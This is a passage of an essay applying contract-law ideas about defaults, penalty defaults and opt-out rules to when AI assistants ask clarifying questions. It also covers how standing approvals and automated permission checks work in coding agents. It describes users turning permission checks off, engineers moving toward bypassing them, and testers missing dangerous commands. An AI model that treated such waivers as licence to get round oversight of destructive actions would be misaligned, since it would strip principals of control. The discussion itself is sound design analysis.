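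In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used a similar procedure with common goods but found only very weak anchoring effects. People may resist an arbitrary number better when they already know roughly what something costs.

An instruction to an AI can be complete without being a good guide to what the principal wants. A manager who has never furnished an office may answer "What is your budget per chair?" with $200 because the last web page they read mentioned that figure. An AI that refused to order chairs without a budget would get the same number. The manager would probably give a more reliable answer after trying two chairs and saying which was more comfortable.

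People can also find out what they want if they think it is worth the effort. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's *Optimal Defaults in Consumer Markets* models consumers who start out uninformed about their own preferences but can make an effort to learn more before choosing a contract term. According to the abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Bar-Gill & Ben-Shahar Paper*, even a bad default may not drive people to opt out when it concerns a technical point they rarely experience. So an annoying default will prompt people to learn what they want only if a better choice is worth more to them than the effort of learning.

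### Requiring a choice about retirement saving

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens when an organisation makes people choose. A large American financial company required new employees to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. After it moved to enrolment by telephone, employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

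Three months after being hired, 69% of employees who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% under the telephone system. Without the form, enrolment took about 30 months to reach the same level. Carroll and colleagues compared people hired before and after the change, rather than assigning them at random. But the 28-point gap is large, and the later catching up suggests that many who didn't enrol at first had put it off.

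The company didn't punish anyone for ignoring the form, and its personnel staff reported that only about 5% did so. Carroll and colleagues think that so many returned it because it came in a packet with other forms that new employees had to complete. The result therefore supports asking for a decision when people are already filling in forms. It is much weaker evidence on whether an unpleasant default would have worked.

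Carroll and colleagues also modelled when requiring people to choose a savings rate is better than setting a default. Requiring a choice tends to be better when people are prone to procrastinate and their needs differ widely. A default tends to be better when people know too little about finance to choose well.

An assistant could apply the same conditions. Suppose it is setting up email for a new office and needs to know how long to keep old messages. If the teams have different legal duties, know what they are and keep postponing the decision, the assistant should require an answer before it opens the first mailbox. If nobody understands the rules on keeping records, a required answer will only be a guess, so the assistant should propose a safe period and suggest that the office consult a lawyer. People also need time to find the answer. The new employees could take the form home, but people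 who must click a box to unblock their screen will choose whatever comes to mind first.

### Users who reveal requirements as they see drafts

Many people give a coding agent a vague request and then correct what it produces. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this habit, using 75 programming tasks with detailed instructions from three existing benchmarks. In its version, a language model plays a senior developer who opens with a brief request, inspects each draft of the code, and raises further requirements one at a time. The original automatic checks then determine whether the finished software is correct.

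The developer is based on *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. The most common type of user in these sessions sends short messages and keeps correcting details until satisfied.

| Model | Tasks solved with full instructions | Tasks solved with gradual requirements | Cost per attempt, full and gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09, $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78, $9.84 |
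| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55, $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96, $6.10 |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when the requirements arrived gradually and cost two to four times as much to run. The small drop for Sonnet could easily be due to chance, since the researchers ran the version with full instructions only once.

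The agents usually found out what the user wanted. A language model judged that the final work of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. Raghavendra and colleagues also examined 287 failed attempts. Programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes they recorded. About 12% were requirements the simulated developer never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

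A more forthcoming user helped only a little. When the simulated developer handed over the requirements on request, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks. That was three more tasks for GPT-5.5 and five more for Opus 4.8 than in the matching runs with the fussier developer. Both models still solved far fewer tasks than they did with full written instructions, perhaps because a user describing a specification in conversation may leave out details that the automatic checks depend on.

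If a principal already knows what they want, this is a good argument for writing it down at the start. We can't infer much from it about people who discover what they want by looking at drafts, because the simulated developer has the complete specification from the beginning and only reveals it slowly. The real sessions may include both kinds of user, and we often can't tell which from the record. For example, "Make the constructor return an error too" could be a requirement the developer had in mind all along or one they thought of while reading the code.

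Other recent tests come closer to including goals that change. *SWE-Together* (2026) reconstructs 109 tasks from real sessions in which users clarified their requests and corrected earlier work. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), simulated users add requests and refine their goals as the work proceeds. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) adds requirements that emerge during the session, but it fixes the evidence for them and the rules that trigger them in advance. A draft can reveal such a requirement without changing what the user wants.

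Some users can't describe their preferences but show them in their habits. A manager who can't explain what makes a good report, for example, may still have corrected the last ten in the same way. *TOM-SWE* (2025) offers some help with such users. Its agents can look through the earlier sessions of simulated users, who have different coding preferences and communication styles drawn from 453 real sessions.

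Researchers would need human participants to find out whether drafts help people form preferences. They could ask people to describe what they want, show them different drafts, and ask again a week later without showing any drafts. If people's final wishes depended mainly on which draft they saw first, the drafts would be shaping their preferences more than revealing them.

### Open questions, options and drafts

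Suppose a manager tells the assistant to "write something for customers about our move to the new building". The assistant could ask what the manager has in mind, offer a choice between a short notice and a longer story with photographs, or write a draft.

| Approach | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | The manager knows the answer and the assistant can't foresee it | The manager invents an answer to satisfy the assistant |
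| Options | There are a few real alternatives that the assistant can describe | The list leaves out what the manager would have preferred |
| Draft | The work is quick to produce, easy to judge and easy to discard | The manager settles for something nearly right |

An open question is the best way to learn something the assistant would never think to list, such as that customers must use the back entrance until May. It works poorly for tone, because the manager will probably answer "professional", which rules out very little.

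Offering options saves the manager from having to describe a preference. The students ranked the keyboard and the trackball sensibly, which suggests that people can often compare things they can't put a value on. But people are more likely to choose an option when it is presented as the middle one, as Simonson (1989) showed in *Choice Based on Reasons*. If an assistant offers notices of 100, 300 and 900 words, the manager may choose 300 mainly because it is in the middle.

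A draft lets the manager react to a detail nobody had thought of, such as a cheerful opening that would annoy customers who now have further to travel. It can also anchor the manager, as the social security digits did, since a manager who sees 300 words may ask for 250 without considering 50. Two short drafts that differ sharply would reduce this risk, provided the assistant says that neither is a recommendation. Two versions of a notice take the manager a minute to read. Two full versions of a large piece of software would take far too much work, so the assistant should show a sketch of the screen or a sample of the output before it builds anything.

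The assistant can also combine these methods. It might ask whether customers need to know anything practical, show two opening paragraphs, and write the rest once the manager has picked one. If the manager picks differently when the assistant reverses the order, the preference is too weak to justify more questions. The manager should also be free to answer "I don't mind". The assistant should then use its judgement about the tone, but not take the answer as permission to stop asking about everything else.

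## When principals opt out of being asked

A manager who answers "I don't mind" waives a single question. Some people waive all questions by putting "never ask me anything, just get on with it" in the assistant's saved instructions. A rule meant to make them specify what they want then no longer affects them. Businesses have long avoided default rules in a similar way, by copying the same clause into every contract they sign.

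### Clauses that reveal nothing

Under the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to tell the carrier. But suppose the carrier's standard form excludes all liability for consequential loss, meaning loss that depends on the customer's own circumstances, such as a mill's lost profits. The customer then gains nothing by mentioning the mill, because the exclusion applies anyway. The customer could ask the carrier to remove the clause, but the clerk who accepts parcels probably has no authority to do that. The carrier has opted out of the default without learning anything about the customer.

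Warranty disclaimers can lose their meaning in the same way. Under the U.C.C., a merchant's goods come with an implied warranty of merchantability, which means roughly that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. Ayres explains that a seller can exclude this warranty by mentioning "merchantability" in the contract or by using a phrase such as "with all faults". A stationer that knows its paper jams printers has more to fear from the warranty than other stationers do, so a disclaimer could serve as a warning to buyers.

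Suppose ten of 100 stationers sell bad paper. If those ten and five others disclaim the warranty, a buyer who sees a disclaimer has a two-in-three chance of getting bad paper. If all 100 copy the disclaimer from the same trade form, the chance is one in ten, the same as before the buyer read the contract.

A contract term distinguishes the two kinds of party only if the parties chose it with their own circumstances in mind. A clause that a lawyer put into a standard form ten years ago, for customers in general, is no evidence about this particular customer.

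### How businesses treat general defaults

Schwartz and Scott (2016) write in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that commercial parties "routinely" contract out of consequential damages. They cite contracts signed by companies such as Boeing, General Motors and Apple. These examples show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

By contrast, businesses seem never to replace the market damages rule, except by agreeing in advance on the sum payable for a breach. If a stationer fails to deliver paper it sold to an office at $40 a box, and the market price is $50, the rule gives the office $10 a box. A court needs only those two prices to apply the rule, whether the goods are paper or wheat. Lost profits differ from buyer to buyer, and often nobody can verify them.

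Schwartz and Scott argue that most useful contract terms resemble lost profits in this respect. A sensible deadline for reporting defects, for example, would be much shorter for wheat, which spoils, than for machines. The drafters of the U.C.C. couldn't write a separate deadline for every trade, so they required notice within a "reasonable" time. That helps businesses very little, because they could easily write "reasonable" themselves, and the word gives a court so much discretion that disputes become more expensive.

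Businesses sometimes choose vague wording themselves. In a University of Missouri database of 690,000 contracts, 190,117 (27.6%) contain a "best efforts" term. But Schwartz and Scott find that parties often add details that show a court what they meant. One distribution agreement listed Mobil's duties, including demonstrating the products to potential customers and forecasting demand every quarter. The database count doesn't show how many of the contracts have a list like this.

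The claim that businesses have little use for general defaults has limits. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024), parties leave most defaults in place most of the time, including most of those on performance and remedies. Some parties may agree with these defaults, and others may never have thought about them. Schwartz and Scott confine their argument to contracts between businesses.

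They are harsher about penalty defaults, which they call a "null set" if the test is whether drafters can create good ones. To create a good one, a drafter would have to know which terms might be efficient, which party has the missing information, and how that party would respond to each possible rule.

Schwartz and Scott also describe Maskin's alternative, which needs no penalty. A carrier promises every customer full compensation and gives a small discount to those who say how much they have at stake. Customers are fully covered either way, so they disclose their stakes to get the discount. Schwartz and Scott aren't sure this would still work if making a believable statement took effort. But an assistant could easily try something similar by sending out orders within the hour if they include a number, and people have less reason to opt out of a reward than of a penalty.

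An office is also better placed than the drafters of the U.C.C. to write good defaults. Schwartz and Scott accept that Delaware can write them for company law, because its rules cover one field and its specialist judges see the same kind of case repeatedly. An office writing rules for its own paper orders is in much the same position. A developer that sets one policy for millions of people in every trade faces the same problem as the drafters, and should expect many of those people to opt out.

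### No-question instructions and standing approvals

People can opt out of an AI's questions by telling it not to ask, or by giving it standing approval to take some kind of action without checking each time. Neither supplies information missing from a request. If a manager forbids questions about paper, the assistant still doesn't know how many boxes to order, so it has to guess, state an assumption or decline. A standing approval to buy paper lets the order go through but doesn't specify how many boxes to buy.

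An instruction not to ask questions can become boilerplate too. Suppose a sales team finds the assistant's questions annoying, so the company adds "Do not ask clarifying questions" to the system prompt for every department. The accounts team now has the instruction, though nobody there chose it or perhaps knows about it. The assistant can't infer from it that the accounts team would rather put up with wrong guesses than answer questions.

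Coding agents offer standing approvals that vary in scope. Users of OpenAI's Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI (2026). They can also set the approval policy to "never", which OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes leaves nothing to review. By default, a person has to approve the automated workflows that run on changes made by GitHub's Copilot coding agent, because those workflows may have access to secrets. An administrator can now waive this requirement for a single project's code repository, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

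Users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing approval, often one broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. But when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

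Anthropic responded by having Claude Code ask less often. In March, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) had introduced an automated check as an option. In August, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The check allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. While the check is on, it ignores the broadest standing approvals. OpenAI made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often when a second agent reviews its requests.

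To compare the check with human review, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had seen 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%, as habituation would predict, but even early in a session, testers stopped only about 17%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the difference is still very large.

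A check like this can replace approval but not a clarifying question. It may stop an assistant from deleting a folder that nobody asked it to delete, but it can't reveal that a conference has raised the office's order from 20 boxes to 35.

### What an opt-out saves and what it gives up

If users approve 97 of every 100 requests, asking changes what happens only 3% of the time. Taken at face value, that means asking is worthwhile only if a wrong action would do more than about 33 times as much harm as the interruption. Many routine actions fall well short of that. Someone who has answered the same request forty times probably also knows better than the developer how disruptive the interruptions are. On this view, an opt-out is evidence that the questions weren't worth asking.

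Users reject 3% of requests, but they might reject more if they read each one. The testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and a high approval rate could mean either that the requests were safe or that users didn't read them.

The average also hides how much the requests differ. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 1,000 times a year, and each request burdens the manager by 2 units. Ten of the requests are for permanent deletions, one of which would do 5,000 units of harm. Waiving every request saves 2,000 units but lets the harm happen. Waiving all but the deletions saves 1,980 and still gives the manager a chance to stop the harmful one. Most of the benefit of an opt-out therefore comes from requests that didn't need protection.

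The high rejection rate for plans, 39%, supports this too. A plan concerns what the user wants, and users evidently have opinions about that. Some rejected plans may have needed only a small change, so the rate doesn't mean that two in five would have turned out badly. It does suggest that people who are tired of approving commands may still want to be asked about the aim of the work.

A principal's decision to opt out of questions is not always good evidence that the questions were worthless. A manager who waives questions about a shared folder accepts a risk for thirty colleagues who never agreed to it. A new employee may turn questions off to look decisive before learning that their office has unusual needs.

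### Ayres's theory of altering rules

An altering rule sets out how people can leave a default, such as the procedure for putting a household's number on a do-not-call list for telemarketers. Ayres gives two reasons not to make leaving as easy as possible. The parties or a court may misunderstand what a change means, and some changes harm outsiders or the people who make them, though not badly enough to justify a ban.

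He names several kinds of altering rule, and most of them could apply to an assistant:

- A clarity-requiring rule demands explicit wording, as the U.C.C. does with "merchantability". "Don't bother me with details" wouldn't stop the assistant asking about payments, but "Don't ask before paying invoices under $200" would.
- A thought-requiring rule makes people consider the decision. The manager might have to enter the largest loss they would accept without being asked.
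- A train-and-test rule explains the consequences and then checks that the person has understood. Before a manager turns off questions about deletions, the assistant could show a folder that contains signed contracts and ask what will happen to them. A manager who answers "You'll check with me first" isn't ready to turn the questions off.
- A password rule accepts only a particular expression. Ayres had better luck at the Thai restaurant with *phet maak*, which is Thai for "very spicy".
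- An impeding rule deliberately makes leaving harder, so that fewer people do it. The assistant could wait a day before a broad waiver takes effect, or require a second person to agree.

An altering rule can also limit who may opt out. Only administrators can use the waiver GitHub describes, and OpenAI lets administrators set requirements that users can't override. This makes sense where a mistake would affect the whole organisation, but it can leave a manager unable to turn off questions that only annoy them.

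People can sometimes agree on their own altering rule. Ayres gives an example from the cotton trade, where merchants who have signed up to the Southern Mill Rules can write "for prompt shipment" to mean within fourteen business days. An office could agree with its assistant that "the usual" means 20 boxes of letter-size paper. A manager who types those two words fills the gap, so the assistant doesn't need to ask.

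Schwartz and Scott object to making defaults hard to leave. A penalty default is meant to make people leave it, so obstacles to leaving defeat its purpose. If lawmakers know that one term is best, they might as well make it mandatory. Schwartz and Scott report Ayres's answer that people differ, and that a rule that is difficult but possible to escape lets out those who least need protection. Schwartz and Scott reply that lawmakers would rarely know enough to set the right level of difficulty. They do accept rules that require a clear statement when people might otherwise overlook a term.

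Much of this disagreement goes away if the obstacle applies to only some ways of avoiding the rule. A manager can avoid "no number, no order" by typing "20" or by turning the rule off. Typing "20" should take no extra effort, since it gives the assistant the information it needs. Making the rule a little harder to turn off doesn't defeat its purpose, because a manager who turns it off hasn't given the assistant any information.

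*When Nudges Fail* (Credit Slips, 2013) distinguishes penalty defaults, which are meant to make people specify what they want, from policy defaults, which lawmakers set at what is good for most people and hope most will keep. Some of an assistant's defaults are policy defaults. Asking before a permanent deletion is one, so turning it off can reasonably take more effort than turning off a question about paper.

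Engineers at the payroll company Gusto grew so tired of permission requests that they were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely, according to Anthropic. Similarly, if a developer makes every waiver difficult, people may choose the broadest one so that they only go through the trouble once. A narrow waiver should therefore take a single click, and a general one should take longer.

### Limits on a waiver

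Designers can limit a waiver by subject, amount and time. If a manager waives questions about paper, the waiver doesn't cover chairs. A limit on the amount should cover the total as well as each purchase, because an assistant with a cap of $500 per order could place 30 orders and spend $15,000.

Time limits matter because people forget what they have waived. *Obsolescence* (Schwartz and Scott, 2021) calls contract rules obsolete when they persist but solve only past problems. A standing approval can become obsolete in the same way. If the office moves to a smaller building, the 20 boxes ordered each month may no longer fit in the storeroom, but the order still goes out. An approval could expire after three months, or earlier if the price rises by 25% or the supplier changes. The session limit on approvals in Codex is stricter.

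Principals who opt out can borrow their wording from the "best efforts" contracts. "Use your judgement about purchases" is about as vague to an assistant as "reasonable" is to a court. An assistant told "Don't ask about routine purchases such as paper, toner and coffee from our usual suppliers" can also infer that it may buy envelopes without asking but should ask before buying a $900 coffee machine.

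Even after a general waiver, an office assistant should still ask before taking a few kinds of action. Good candidates are permanent deletions, payments to someone the office has never paid before, and actions that would mainly harm people who didn't agree to the waiver. Anthropic's automated check is stricter about some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. It is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants one has to leave the mode that uses the check or do it personally. For most actions, an office assistant doesn't need a ban like this and can ask instead.

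The list of kinds of questions the AI still asks after a manager has turned questions off has to stay short, because a manager who still gets twelve kinds will look for a way to turn those off too.

### A waiver that still conveys information

The 100 managers from the earlier example now order paper every month for a year. As before, 90 want 20 boxes and ten want some other number, a wrong order costs 50, and answering a question costs 2. On first use, the assistant shows each manager two options, neither preselected: "Order 20 boxes every month without asking" and "Ask me each time". Reading and choosing costs 1. In this example, 85 of the 90 typical managers and one of the ten atypical ones choose the first option, the waiver.

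| | Company copies the waiver to everyone | Each manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Managers with the waiver | 100 | 86 |
| Atypical managers among them | 10 (10%) | 1 (about 1%) |
| Atypical managers among the rest | None | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Wrong orders a month | 10 | 1 |
| Total cost over the year | 6,000 | 1,036 |

Asking everyone every month would cost 2,400. The chosen waiver does better because it separates the two kinds of manager almost completely, so the assistant can guess confidently for 86 managers and save its questions for a group in which most people need them. The copied waiver has the same wording, but the assistant learns nothing from it because every manager has it.

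The result depends on atypical managers choosing correctly. If four of them, rather than one, picked the waiver by mistake, the yearly cost would be 2,764, more than the cost of always asking. That could easily happen if the waiver were preselected, or if its label read "Skip unnecessary questions" and didn't mention 20 boxes.

It also helps if mistakes are easy to reverse. More than half of the 1,036 comes from the one atypical manager who gets the wrong amount of paper twelve times. If the assistant reports each order and that manager switches to "Ask me each time" after the first one, the total falls to 509, including the 1 added by switching.

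The assistant could learn more by offering a third option. Schwartz and Scott describe sellers who offer buyers a menu of contracts and learn about their demand from their choices. This may leave buyers worse off, because the seller can charge more to those who value the goods most. An assistant that works for the office has no motive to profit from the manager's choice, so it can safely add "Order 20 boxes without asking, except in the months I name". If the manager picks this and names March and September, the assistant knows when to expect an unusual order and needs to ask only two questions a year instead of twelve.
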